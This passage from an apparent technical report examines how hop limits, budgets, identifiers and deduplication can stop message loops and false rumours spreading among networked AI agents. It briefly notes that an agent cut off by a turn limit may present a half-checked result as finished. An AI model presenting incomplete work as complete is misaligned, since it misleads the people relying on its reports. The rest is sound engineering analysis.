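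- Each automatic reply should normally go to only one address, which prevents the multiplication in sorcerer's apprentice mode.
- An out-of-office program should reply only if the message explicitly names its owner as a recipient. This keeps it from answering everything on a mailing list.
- The reply can have an empty return path. The return path is the address to which mail servers send notices of failed delivery, and Bernstein notes in *Envelope information* that it may be blank. A program must not answer a message that has no return address.

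Suppose Anna writes to Ben just before both go away. Ben's program sends an out-of-office notice. If Anna's program obeys the label, the exchange ends. If it ignores the label, the empty return path should still stop it from replying. If it sends a notice anyway, Ben's program doesn't answer, because it has already written to Anna that week. Only one of the two programs needs to follow these rules, which is useful in a network where nobody controls all the software.

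Moore also advises against including much of the original message in a reply. Otherwise somebody could use the replying program to send harmful text under another person's name and hide where it came from. This advice is easy to apply to an out-of-office notice but hard to apply to agent B, whose main job is to repeat what others have said.

The ban on answering automatic messages would be far too strict for most agent networks, because nearly every message between agents is automatic. An out-of-office notice doesn't need a reply, but a request from a finance agent to an IT agent does. Moore similarly distinguishes programs that reply on a person's behalf from programs that provide a service by email, and exempts the second kind from the seven-day rule. A workable label for agents would probably have to indicate whether a message needs an answer. Agents could then leave thanks and acknowledgements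 unanswered and still respond to requests.

The limit on repeat replies is easier to apply to AI agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent kept answering the same emails. A program that recorded each email's identifier and allowed only one reply to each would have prevented this without relying on the agent's judgement. This rule is better for agents than a limit of one reply per person every seven days, which would also block the answer to a second, different question.

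### Deciding when to stop spreading news

In a gossip protocol, each computer passes news to others that it picks at random, so nobody has to plan the routes. Each computer then needs a rule for when to stop passing on a piece of news. Alan Demers and colleagues at Xerox studied this problem in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1987) because Xerox had to keep many copies of a company directory up to date.

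In one of their methods, a server with a new entry keeps contacting other servers at random. Whenever it reaches one that already has the entry, it loses interest with probability 1/*k*, and it stops spreading the entry once it has lost interest. With a higher *k*, servers persist for longer. In a large network, the share *s* of servers that never hear the news satisfies

$$s = e^{-(k+1)(1-s)}$$

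This gives about 20% for *k* = 1, 6% for *k* = 2, 2% for *k* = 3 and 0.7% for *k* = 4. Raising *k* from 1 to 4 also increases the average number of messages per server from about 1.6 to 5. No value of *k* guarantees that every server receives the update, so Demers and colleagues added a slower backup process in which pairs of servers compare their whole databases and fill in what is missing.

These servers stop forwarding a news item when they receive it again, whereas some language models were more likely to accept a claim when it was repeated.

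Deleting an entry turned out to be harder than spreading one. If one server deletes an entry, its neighbours still have the old copy and will pass it back as though it were new. Demers and colleagues therefore had servers spread a notice of the deletion, called a death certificate. Servers can't store these certificates forever, and an old copy that turns up after they have been discarded will revive the entry, just as an old article can return to a Usenet server that no longer has a record of it. To prevent this, they had a few servers keep the certificates for much longer and send them out again if an old copy appeared.

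The manufacturer would have the same difficulty retracting its rumour. If C just deleted the entry about the plant, B could restore it from last week's briefing. C would need to keep a record that the claim was withdrawn and send that record to everyone who had received the claim.

### Identifiers made from the content

A Usenet identifier is only a label, so it doesn't show whether the message's text has changed. Some newer systems compute the identifier from the message itself. Nostr, an open social media protocol, does this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single letter changes. The input includes the post's text, its time and the author's public key, a long number that identifies the author. The author also signs the code cryptographically.

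Nostr's servers, called relays, can therefore pass on a post but can't alter it unnoticed. A reader who gets the same post from five relays sees the same identifier five times and keeps one copy. But if someone else publishes exactly the same words, or the author does so again a second later, the new post has a different identifier, so comparing identifiers doesn't catch the repeated statement.

Matrix, an open protocol for chat, also links each message to the ones before it. Each new message lists the IDs of the latest messages its server had, and in current versions those IDs are hashes. A server that finds an unknown ID in the list can detect that it has missed a message and request it. The links can't form a circle, because a message would have to contain the hash of one that didn't exist yet. But the links show only what came before a message, not what it is based on, so a message saying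 that a plant will close might link to one about lunch.

### What survives when relays rewrite messages

Almost all these methods assume that relays pass on message bodies unchanged. Allbery and Lindsey require that servers not modify an article's body in any way, and that they reject an unacceptable article instead of correcting it. The aim is that everyone who reads the article with a given Message-ID reads the same article. They are cautious because a slightly bad decision on one computer can be devastating when thousands of computers repeat it within minutes.

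Even a well-meant edit to a message in transit can stop some readers from seeing it. Horton and Adams discuss a message posted to two discussion groups, which passes through a server whose neighbour carries only one of them. The server could remove the name of the other group before forwarding the message. But the edited version could later reach servers that carry both groups, and their readers would not find it in the omitted group. Since both versions have the same Message-ID, a server that received the edited one first would also discard the correct one as a duplicate.

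Usenet had one kind of relay that rewrote messages, the gateway, and it caused a lot of trouble. According to Allbery and Lindsey, converting an article for another medium is very likely to damage the protection against duplicates, and the most common result is a loop that keeps reposting old articles. Agents that summarise are more like gateways than like ordinary servers, so the precautions for gateways are worth examining.

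Allbery and Lindsey describe a pair of gateways that carried messages both ways between Usenet discussion groups and mailing lists. The gateways kept the Message-ID wherever possible, so that the ordinary history file could catch returning messages. In case a mailing list replaced the Message-ID, the gateway to email also added its own tag, and the gateway to Usenet discarded anything with that tag. In case the list removed the tag too, the gateway to Usenet recorded which computer had delivered each email, and the gateway to email refused any article that had come from the list's server. This last check worked however much the list had altered the message, but only if the email had made a single hop. Error notices went to an address that fed no mailing list. Together these measures worked in practice, but Allbery and Lindsey warn that they are harder to apply when different people run the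 gateways.

The same distinction between the text and the information around it decides which of the older methods agents can use.

| Method | What it relies on | If an agent rewrites the message |
|---|---|---|
| Hop limit | A number outside the text | Works if software copies the number to the new message |
| Path list | Names outside the text | Works if software copies the list to the new message |
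| Split horizon | Knowing which neighbour supplied an item | Works for single items, but not for a summary of several sources |
| Limit on repeat replies | The sender or the message being answered | Works as before |
| Message-ID and history | A label that stays with one text | Works only if the label is kept, and may then discard a changed version |
| Gossip stopping rule | Recognising that others already have the news | Works only if the label is kept |
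| Identifier computed from content | The exact text | Fails at the first change |

The methods that still work need ordinary software, not the language model, to copy the information from the incoming message to the new one, because a model can drop a hop count from a header just as it can drop "may" from a sentence. The software also needs a record of which incoming message the new one continues. If it treats B's briefing as a new message, the hop count starts again from zero, as it does for an automatic email reply. If B has drawn on ten messages with ten different counts, the safest choice is to carry over the highest count.

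Keeping the identifier is riskier, because it may then belong to several texts with different meanings. Usenet's moderators, who may edit articles before publication, are in this position, and Allbery and Lindsey encourage them to keep the Message-ID unless they have significantly changed the article. Among agents, a tiny edit such as changing "may" to "will" can be the significant one, so a system that ignores small edits might throw away the cautious version because the confident one arrived first. (Recognising claims that agents have reworded is a problem for a later section.)

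One way around this is encapsulation. Allbery and Lindsey recommend it to gateways when an article has to travel through another medium and back. The gateway puts the entire article, including its headers, inside the new message, and the receiver can extract it unchanged. B could likewise attach A's original message to the briefing. An identifier computed from the content would then be useful again, because it would prove that the attachment was intact. But the attachments would take up much of the context window space that B's summary was meant to save.

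Path lists have a different weakness, because they apply to whole messages but a rumour is a single claim. Suppose B's briefing contains thirty claims, including a rumour that came from A, and the software attaches a merged list of everyone who contributed. If A followed BGP's rule and rejected any message whose list included A, it would block its own rumour but also lose the other twenty-nine claims.

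## Can hop limits and budgets stop loops among AI agents?

A hop limit can end a message loop among agents if the software around them carries the count from each message to the next. The main agent frameworks mostly limit the number of turns instead, and developers can add budgets for tokens, time and money. These limits keep a loop from running forever, but they do little against a false claim, which can cause harm in two hops.

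### The rule

Ordinary software should do the counting, not the language model. With a hop limit of 5, the rule works like this:

1. An agent starts a new piece of work by sending a message, and its software attaches the number 5.
2. Whenever a message arrives, the receiving agent's software lowers the number by one.
3. Anything the receiver sends because of that message, including a reply, carries the lowered number.
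4. At zero, the agent can still read the message, but its software refuses to send anything further because of it. The software tells the original sender, or a person, that the message has run out of hops.

Without that notice, the sender might assume that its message got lost and send it again with a fresh 5.

Replies have to count toward the hop limit, or two agents that thank each other for every message would never reach it. With a limit of 5, they stop after five messages. But a question and its answer use two hops, so the same limit allows two agents with real work to discuss only two questions and answers, plus one more message.

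If the agents have different owners, the receiver can't rely on the sender to set a sensible hop limit. The receiver's software can apply its own maximum, as email servers do when they count "Received:" lines, and reduce an incoming limit of 500 to 5.

A hop limit controls how far a message travels, not how many copies agents make of it. Suppose each agent forwards every message to three others, a fan-out of 3, and the limit is 5. One message then causes

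$$3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363$$

deliveries. In a network of ten agents, that is about 36 copies per agent, and each copy starts another run of a language model. A sixth hop would raise the total to 1,092.

If each of the ten agents forwards a given message only once, to three recipients, there are at most 10 × 3 = 30 deliveries, with or without a hop limit. Without this rule, even a hop limit of 3 allows 39. But enforcing the rule requires software that recognises a returning message even after agents have reworded it, so a hop limit is a useful backup for when the software misses one.

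### How the count gets lost

Step 3 fails if the software treats agent B's briefing as a new message, because the rumour about the valve supplier then starts again at 5. The number also resets whenever an agent summarises a thread, opens a new conversation or is started by a timer. A run started by a timer has no incoming message to copy the number from. The relay between Ash and Flux in *Agents of Chaos* included a timer.

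Some commercial software sends a count of delegation depth with messages. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes the message format of Agent Mesh, a product that connects agents. An agent that delegates work attaches the count, called callDepth, and each agent has a limit on how deep delegation can go. The count is separate from the message text, so no language model has to copy it.

A limit on delegation depth can miss a loop that runs through an orchestrator. For example, an orchestrator might ask a researcher for sources, get an answer, ask a writer for a draft, get an answer, and go back to the researcher. Each request is only one level deep, however often the cycle repeats. A hop count that fell with every request and reply would eventually reach zero and end the loop.

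Shared memory also resets the hop count. Agent C files the rumour in the supplier database, and when agent A finds it a week later, the entry has no hop count. C's software could store the remaining hops with the entry, and A's software could apply them to whatever A writes next. But then a single entry with no hops left in A's search results would stop A from sending anything, even about an unrelated supplier. To avoid this, the software would have to track which of A's sentences rely on which entry, and that requires a provenance record for each claim.

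### Turns, tokens, time and money

A budget limits the work agents do, whether or not anyone can tell which message led to which. The usual kinds catch different problems.

| Limit on | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | An agent that keeps calling the model | A few very long turns |
| Tokens | Conversations that keep growing | Agents that wait without writing anything |
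| Time | Agents that wait for each other | A fast loop that spends a lot before the deadline |
| Money | Heavy use of expensive models and paid tools | A slow loop on a cheap model |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several independent stopping conditions, including a cap on steps, typically 20 to 50. An example program from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, is much stricter and stops after five model calls or 15,000 tokens, whichever comes first.

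A turn limit alone can be misleading because later turns often use more tokens. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole conversation every time. Twenty-five turns would use 325,000 tokens in total, while fifty would use 1,275,000, about four times as many.

Even if each agent's budget is sensible, the team's total can be too large. Ten agents with 50 turns each can take 500 turns, and if each agent can start helpers that get 50 turns of their own, the total has no upper limit. The software should therefore divide a parent agent's remaining budget among its helpers instead of giving each of them a new one. A parent with $10 left and five helpers could give each at most $2.

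Limits on pairs of agents have a similar weakness. OpenClaw, the program that ran the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, now has a guard against bots that keep answering each other. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, a pair can by default exchange 20 messages in 60 seconds before OpenClaw suppresses their exchange for a minute. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so they could in principle exchange 900 messages a minute without any pair exceeding its limit. The messaging service Telegram gives better advice in its *Bot-to-bot communication*, which is that developers should limit depth and time both for each pair and globally.

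The 20-message guard also lets slow loops continue. Two agents that each take ten seconds to reply exchange only six messages a minute, or 8,640 a day. But when the guard does act, even a one-minute pause can permanently end a simple loop, because each agent sends a message only in reply to the last one, and a message the software drops gets no reply.

### Two agents that never finish

In a livelock, agents keep working but make no progress. Anhaia's *Multi-Agent Handoff With Ownership Boundaries Nobody Crosses* describes a case that one development team reported. A research agent kept handing work back to a writing agent with the status "needs_more_sources", and the writing agent kept returning it with the status "draft_incomplete". A budget limit stopped the run after 14 minutes, 47 handoffs and $9.12.

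This anecdote is second-hand, but it gives a sense of scale. The loop cost about $39 an hour, so without a budget limit it might have gone unnoticed overnight. At 19 cents per handoff, the 363 deliveries in the earlier example would cost about $70, and the 30 deliveries about $6.

Agents can stay in livelock without breaking their own limits. Suppose each agent can take ten turns per task, each handoff counts as a new task, and an agent needs three turns before it hands the work back. Neither agent reaches its limit, but 47 handoffs add up to 141 turns. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programs in which work goes back and forth between an agent and an evaluator, where a cap on turns within each call doesn't limit the number of calls.

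In a deadlock, by contrast, the agents do nothing because each is waiting for the other. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns in its guidance that each operation can look healthy during a deadlock. Waiting agents use no tokens and take no turns, so only a time limit will catch them.

To detect livelock, software can hash the agents' shared state (the draft, the list of sources and the task's status) after each handoff and check whether it has changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests treating three identical outputs or file states in a row as a sign that an agent is stuck.

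A test that compares only consecutive states misses agents that undo each other's work. If a writer adds a paragraph, an editor deletes it and the writer puts it back, no two consecutive states match. The software can catch this by comparing each state with all earlier ones, much as a Usenet server compares each identifier with its history file. It must also ignore details such as the time of the last edit, which would make every state look new. Even then, an exact comparison will miss a paragraph that returns in different words.

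Requiring measurable progress from each handoff is safer. Suppose a report has 12 open requirements, and the orchestrator allows another handoff only if the last one closed at least one of them. As long as nobody can add requirements, the work takes at most 12 handoffs. This rule needs an outside check on what counts as closed, because in Anhaia's example neither agent trusted the other's idea of "done". The team solved this by giving both agents a fixed handoff format and one explicit signal that the work was finished.

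### What the protocols provide

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for messages between agents from different companies. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Its message format has no field for a hop count, a hop limit or depth. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists its fields, which include identifiers for the message, the task and the wider conversation, and a field for other metadata.

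Developers could put a hop count in that space, but an agent from another company might ignore it. A2A also lets an agent declare an extension that others must support to use that agent. A group of companies could therefore agree on a hop-limit extension and require it of each other's agents.

Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)* describes a different limit, which its Hermes agent adds to A2A. Each conversation gets five turns by default, to keep two agents from answering each other forever. OpenClaw has the same default for direct exchanges between its own agents. The two settings have almost the same name, so one project may well have copied the other, and the match is weak evidence that five is a good number. The count also restarts whenever an agent opens a new conversation.

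The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, which mainly connects agents to tools and data, does not require a hop count. Since the July 2026 revision, each request has had to carry its protocol version and the client's capabilities. That revision also removed sessions, so a server must track repeated calls some other way if it is to count them. One MCP feature lets a server repeatedly ask a model to use tools, and the specification mentions a cap on the number of rounds only as something the server "might" apply. The July revision deprecated this feature with a twelve-month transition, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains.

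The base format in Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a program send a notification, a one-way message to which the receiver must not respond. Agents could use something similar for acknowledgements to prevent needless replies, although the receiver could still start a separate exchange about the same matter.

Standards for agents are at an earlier stage at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the rules for email and internet routing. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* proposes work on long-lived sessions and a general framework for collaboration. *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao, Liu and Krishnan, 2026) goes further and describes a set of protocols, but it is a working draft that hasn't been adopted as a standard. The June version, published through the IETF (2026), lists the lack of a model for delegation across several hops as a gap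 in existing protocols. That gap concerns authorisation, meaning which agent can act on whose behalf, so filling it wouldn't necessarily stop loops.

Both A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can carry trace identifiers, codes that mark messages and tool calls as parts of one job. Openlayer, which makes monitoring software, says A2A carries the identifier in the web request's header. An MCP proposal gives it a standard place in each request's metadata.

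A trace identifier makes a team-wide limit possible, though it doesn't enforce one. All 363 deliveries in the earlier example could share one identifier, and a central program could count them and stop the job at 50. A hop limit can't do this, because each copy of a message carries only its own hop count, which doesn't show how many other copies exist. But like a hop count, the identifier is lost when an agent picks up the work from a database or a timer starts a new run. The software will then create a new identifier unless someone has stored the old one.

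### What the frameworks provide

Most popular frameworks have some kind of built-in limit. Hou and colleagues list a maximum number of iterations in LangChain and CrewAI, a recursion limit in LangGraph, a maximum number of turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and a choice of stopping conditions in AutoGen. Developers can still leave a limit out, switch it off, or put it on the wrong loop.

To find out how often this happens, Hou and colleagues built a program that checks an agent's code, without running it, for repeated paths with no effective limit. They applied it to 6,549 projects on GitHub and confirmed 68 such paths in 47 of them (0.7%). Only 14 of the 68 were conversations among several agents, while 17 were retries after an error and 16 were repeated tool calls.

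One of the repeated tool calls was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added the message "Respond with a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each message stayed in the conversation, so every failed attempt made the next prompt longer.

The 0.7% is the share of projects that could loop forever, whether or not they ever did. It is an underestimate, because a manual check found seven cases that the program had missed. The search did not cover agents that stay within a limit but make no progress, so it provides little evidence of how common livelock is.

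Some developers let the model decide when to stop. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a paper on a formal language for describing agents, examined 663 agent configurations from GitHub and found an iteration cap in 86. Many of the others may have been safe, because the framework can end the run. But some ended a conversation only when a message contained an agreed phrase, which works only if a model eventually writes it.

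Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code limits how often one sender can repeat messages between a user's own sessions, drops identical messages that arrive close together, and queues at most 50. When it drops a message from a session on the same machine, it tells that session not to resend it right away. Otherwise, the sender might try again and create the traffic that the limits were meant to prevent.

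GitHub's system for running agents avoids some loops by not letting bots start new runs. An example in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* adds limits of five runs per user per hour, 60 minutes for each job and two hours for the workflow. But by default, the hourly limit exempts users with permission to change the project, so an agent working through such a user's account might be exempt too.

### What a limit costs

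No published experiment seems to have compared networks of AI agents with and without a hop limit, so the best setting is unknown. Hou and colleagues counted cases where limits were missing, and the companies' documentation gives default values without evidence of how well they work.

A low limit can easily stop more legitimate jobs than loops. Suppose 1 in 200 jobs gets stuck in a loop, and 1 in 20 of the others needs more than 30 turns. Out of 1,000 jobs, a limit of 30 turns would stop 5 loops and about 50 legitimate jobs. Sending a warning at 30 turns and stopping the job at, say, 150 would be better, unless each turn is expensive or does something irreversible.

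Checks for repetition can also stop legitimate work. An agent that asks every minute whether a long calculation has finished will keep getting the same answer, although nothing is wrong. OpenClaw left its guard against repeated tool calls off by default because strict settings could block legitimate calls, according to OpenSkyNet's *Tool-loop detection*, an April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's documentation.

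How the software responds when an agent reaches the limit also matters. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error, which is clear but may waste the work already done. AWS recommends handing the task to a person once the agent has used up its retries. MCP suggests that a server can switch off the model's tools in the last round to force a final answer. This saves the work, but the agent may present a half-checked result as finished. The software should therefore attach a note that the limit ended the job.

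None of this would have stopped the manufacturer's rumour. It went from A to B and from B to C, which is two hops, and then stayed in the database until A searched for it. Only a limit of 1 would have kept it out of the database, but that would also have prevented B from sending C any news it had received from A. In a full mesh even a limit of 1 is too high, because every agent can receive a false claim directly from the agent that first makes it.

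A hop limit can also block a correction. Suppose the limit is three, but the rumour has travelled six hops because a summary reset its count halfway. If A discovers the mistake and sends a retraction under the same limit, the retraction will stop after three hops, and the agents further along will keep the false claim. Retractions therefore need a higher limit than ordinary messages.

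## How can agents recognise a duplicate that has been reworded?

Software can recognise a reworded duplicate by checking an identifier that stayed attached to it or by comparing the texts. A good comparison can distinguish a rewording from a denial, but it can't show whether two matching claims came from the same source.

Three sentences bring out the differences between the methods:

- **Original:** "The bridge closed on Tuesday."
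- **Rewording:** "The crossing has been shut since Tuesday, officials say."
- **Denial:** "The bridge did not close on Tuesday."

An exact hash, like the one Nostr computes for its posts, doesn't match either of the other two sentences to the original. It would fail even if a relay changed only "closed" to "shut".

### An identifier from the origin

The simplest alternative to comparing text is to track each claim by an identifier. The agent that first reports the closure assigns one, such as "bridge-17", and each relay's software copies it to the new version. A receiver that keeps a list of the identifiers it has seen, like Usenet's history file, will recognise the duplicate however much the wording has changed.

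If another observer wrote the denial, it has its own identifier and is not removed as a duplicate. If a relay inserted "not" by mistake, the message is still labelled "bridge-17", so the receiver should compare versions with the same identifier before deleting any.

This method fails if one relay drops the identifier. It also fails if two agents read the same press release and each create a new identifier, unless both record which press release they read.

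### Counting shared words

Without an identifier, software can measure how many words two texts share. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words in both texts by the number of different words in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The original and the rewording share only two of their 12 different words ("the" and "Tuesday"), or 17%. The original and the denial share four of eight, or 50%, so by this measure the denial is three times as similar to the original as the rewording is.

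MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s, estimates this overlap from short signatures. The software uses a hash function to give every word a number and keeps the smallest number in each text. The original and the denial contain eight different words between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two texts keep the same number only if that word is in both, as four of the eight are, so the chance of a match is 4/8, the same as the overlap. Repeating this with 128 different hash functions gives each text a signature of 128 numbers, and the share that match estimates the overlap with a typical error of about four percentage points.

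SimHash, a method from Moses Charikar, gives each word a code of, say, 64 bits. Each bit of a text's fingerprint is the value, 1 or 0, that most of its words have at that position. On average, the original's fingerprint would match the denial's in 48 bits and the rewording's in about 39, compared with 32 for two texts with no words in common.

Both methods are fast and good at finding near-copies. *DecomposeRL* (2026) used MinHash with a 70% threshold to clean a collection of claims, but needed a second method because MinHash misses paraphrases. At that threshold, neither bridge sentence would match the original. But some software first reduces words to their stems, so "closed" and "close" count as the same word. The denial would then share five of seven words with the original, or 71%, and the software would delete it as a duplicate.

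### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar embeddings. Software compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction as vectors. This largely handles synonyms, since "closed" and "shut" have similar embeddings, but it can still mistake a denial for a duplicate.

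Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran almost the same test as the one with the bridge. The original was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and the rewording was "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine embedding models rated the original closer to its denial than to the rewording, and the ninth rated them equally close. In a larger set of sentences, rewordings that people had judged nearly equivalent to the original usually outscored the denial, but the denial still scored higher in almost a quarter of those cases.

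One of the nine models scored the rewording 0.88 and the denial 0.96. A threshold of 0.85 would accept both, 0.92 would accept only the denial, and 0.97 would accept neither. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the general rule that if a wrong match scores higher than a right one, every threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one.

Embeddings can also miss differences in certainty. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025), a strong embedding model gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real." Retraining the model on negated and hedged sentences changed these scores to 0.39 and 0.85, but lowered its score for finding relevant documents from 43 to 36. A system might therefore need one embedding model for searching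 its memory and another for finding duplicates.

### Checking whether each text implies the other

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Some specialised language models estimate whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A two-way test runs such a model in both directions and treats the texts as equivalent only if each entails the other.

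The denial fails this test because it contradicts the original. The rewording passes in only one direction. If the crossing has been shut since Tuesday, then the bridge closed on Tuesday, assuming that the crossing is the bridge and the officials are right. But the original doesn't imply that the bridge is still shut or that officials said anything. Cao and Dou, who classify changes to claims this way, would label the rewording "expanded".

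One agent might report that a bridge closed on Tuesday, and another that "officials say the bridge, which closed on Tuesday, is still shut." If software deletes the second report as a duplicate, it loses the news that the bridge is still shut. If it keeps the whole sentence as a new claim, it may count the closure twice. It is better to split the sentence. The closure on Tuesday is a repeat, the continuing closure is new, and "officials say" belongs in the record of sources.

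| Method | Original and rewording | Original and denial |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | No match | No match |
| Identifier from the origin | Match, if every relay kept it | Match only if a relay changed the original |
| Word overlap | 17% | 50%, or 71% with word stems |
| Embedding similarity | Probably high | Probably even higher |
| Two-way entailment | Entailment in one direction | Contradiction |

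*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) measured how much the entailment test helps. Its system summarises several news articles about the same event and uses embeddings to group claims that seem to match. Embeddings place "30 killed" close to "47 killed", so the system then checks each match with two-way entailment. With this test, 90% of the pairs it joined were correct, compared with 71% without it.

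The test can also reveal a lost hedge, because "The supplier will close its plant" entails "The supplier may close its plant", but not the other way round. Entailment in either direction is reason enough to check whether two claims have the same origin, so an agent counting evidence should not treat the firmer sentence as a separate report just because it fails the two-way test.

### Repeated messages and repeated evidence

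Agents look for duplicates to avoid processing the same message again and to avoid becoming overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. An agent can tell from a message's content whether it is worth processing, but it needs to know where the message came from to tell whether it adds evidence.

Suppose two drivers separately find the bridge closed and both write "The bridge closed on Tuesday." Any comparison of the texts will mark these messages as duplicates. An agent planning delivery routes can ignore one of them, but an agent deciding whether the closure is real has two witnesses. If two agents instead summarise the same police report, one might write that sentence and the other a rewording that adds that the bridge is still shut. The route planner may want both summaries for the added detail, but the agent checking the closure has only one piece of evidence, because both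 came from the same report.

Software can serve both purposes if it merges matching claims but keeps all their sources. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) does this for claims from research papers, so a claim from five papers still counts as stronger than a claim from one. The extra weight is right if each paper has its own data, but not if four of them merely cite the fifth.

### What each error costs

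An agent that mistakes independent reports for duplicates can discard real corroboration, and one that misses a duplicate can become too confident. In the earlier example of two reports from sources that are each right 80% of the time, the first error leaves the agent 80% confident when it should be 94% confident, and the second raises its confidence to 94% when it should stay at 80%.

A false match can also make answers less accurate. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) asked four small models questions about fictional events and gave them documents that contained the answers. The models could not know the answers from training. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,900 questions.

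| Documents supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One document | 72.6% |
| Five identical copies | 72.1% |
| Five rewordings of one document | 71.6% |
| Five separately written documents | 87.8% |

Removing the copies would have saved space in the context window with almost no loss. But a filter that kept only one document for each fact would also have removed four of the five separately written ones, and with them most or all of the improvement. These documents probably helped by presenting the fact in forms easier to find, such as an encyclopedia entry instead of a social media post. The smallest model had the largest gain over copies, 24.7 percentage points, so stronger models may benefit less.

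*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) shows that unrecognised rewordings of one document can sway a model more than separate documents do. Four models answered controversial yes-or-no questions and then read up to ten documents that argued for the opposite answer. Rewordings of a single document changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer in 75.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for separate documents. The other three models showed the same pattern. The effect was weaker when the models had already seen one document on each side.

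Repetition had little effect in Ross and colleagues' experiment, probably because the models had no existing opinion to overturn. The models in both studies are much less capable than those of late 2026, and some newer ones are much better at discounting repeated reports. But if rewordings do sway a model, software that groups them by origin can help.

### Where to set the threshold

A higher similarity threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. At a threshold of 0.70, about 90% of the matches were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.97 made 97% of the matches correct with one of the two methods tested, but that method then found only about a fifth of the real duplicates.

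The right threshold depends on the embedding model. *FACTors* (2025) needed a similarity of 0.88 for 95% of its matches between fact-checked claims to be correct, based on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs. *CREDENCE* (2026) chose 0.92 for a different model. At 0.80, it wrongly counted pairs such as "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" as duplicates. A memory system from Microsoft used 0.559 with a third model. Some of the models in Cao's study gave scores above 0.6 to sentences that people considered unrelated, so a threshold of 0.559 would count almost any pair as duplicates with those models.

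A threshold can also fail when the kind of text changes. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) studied semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an earlier one. They tested fixed thresholds on five streams of questions, under three limits on wrong answers ranging from 0.5% to 2%. Thresholds of 0.97 to 0.99 stayed within the limit in only 9 or 10 of the 15 tests. At worst, the 0.97 threshold produced ten times as many wrong answers as allowed.

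Their own system kept errors within the limit in all 15 cases. It still sends a random sample of apparent matches to the language model, checks whether the stored answers would have been right, and accepts fewer matches if errors exceed the limit. At the highest load, it cut the average waiting time by 32%, compared with 24% for an earlier cache with an error limit. Agents could similarly process a small share of the messages they would otherwise have suppressed. This would reveal false matches, but not how many duplicates the agents missed.

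False matches also become more likely as the memory grows. If the software wrongly joins one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, a new claim has on average one false match in a memory of 10,000 entries. Developers therefore need to test a threshold on a memory of realistic size. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) used a sensible method for choosing one. The researchers mentioned the same things repeatedly in different words and looked for the threshold that best joined these mentions while keeping mentions of different things separate.

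### Deduplicating an agent's memory

Removing duplicates from an agent's memory can save a lot of space with little harm, but merging entries into summaries is riskier. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, tested the Microsoft system on 120,000 events from a software project. Deduplication and forgetting together shrank the memory by 58%. The system scored 97.2% on keeping events that later work would refer to, compared with 75.4% for keeping everything.

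On 500 questions about earlier conversations, deduplication alone scored 76.8%, close to the 78.4% for the full memory. When the system merged related entries into summaries, accuracy dropped to 48.4%, because the summaries left out details needed to answer the questions. Kerestecioglu and colleagues conclude that a memory system should deduplicate and not summarise. Their method compares embeddings without calling a large language model, so it needs little compute.

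A language model can make finer distinctions but needs more computation. *MemRefine* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings only to suggest pairs of similar entries. A language model then decides whether to delete one, merge them or keep both. Halving one type of memory this way lowered the answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, only from 0.401 to 0.390. At 30% of the original size, the score was 0.363. Fixed rules did about as well when there was plenty of space, but much worse when space was tight. The model makes these decisions during maintenance, so users don't have to wait for them.

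To save space, that model is instructed to delete one of two entries that contain the same facts in different words. This is sensible for an agent's notes on a conversation, but in a shared memory it could destroy evidence, such as the second driver's report about the bridge. *AIM* (2026), which is designed for several agents, has a similar weakness. For each new entry, a language model chooses whether to create it, update an old one or do nothing because the memory already contains the information. If it does nothing, the memory keeps no record of the second witness unless the software adds the new source to the existing entry. *AIM* also gives the model every entry that the new one could match, which takes more computation as the memory grows.

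*MemGuard* (2026) stores lessons from completed tasks and looks for duplicates by comparing fields such as the type of task, the action and the tool, so differences in wording matter less. When it merges records into a summary, it keeps the identifiers of all the original records. An agent can then count the records and, if each one names its source, count their separate origins.

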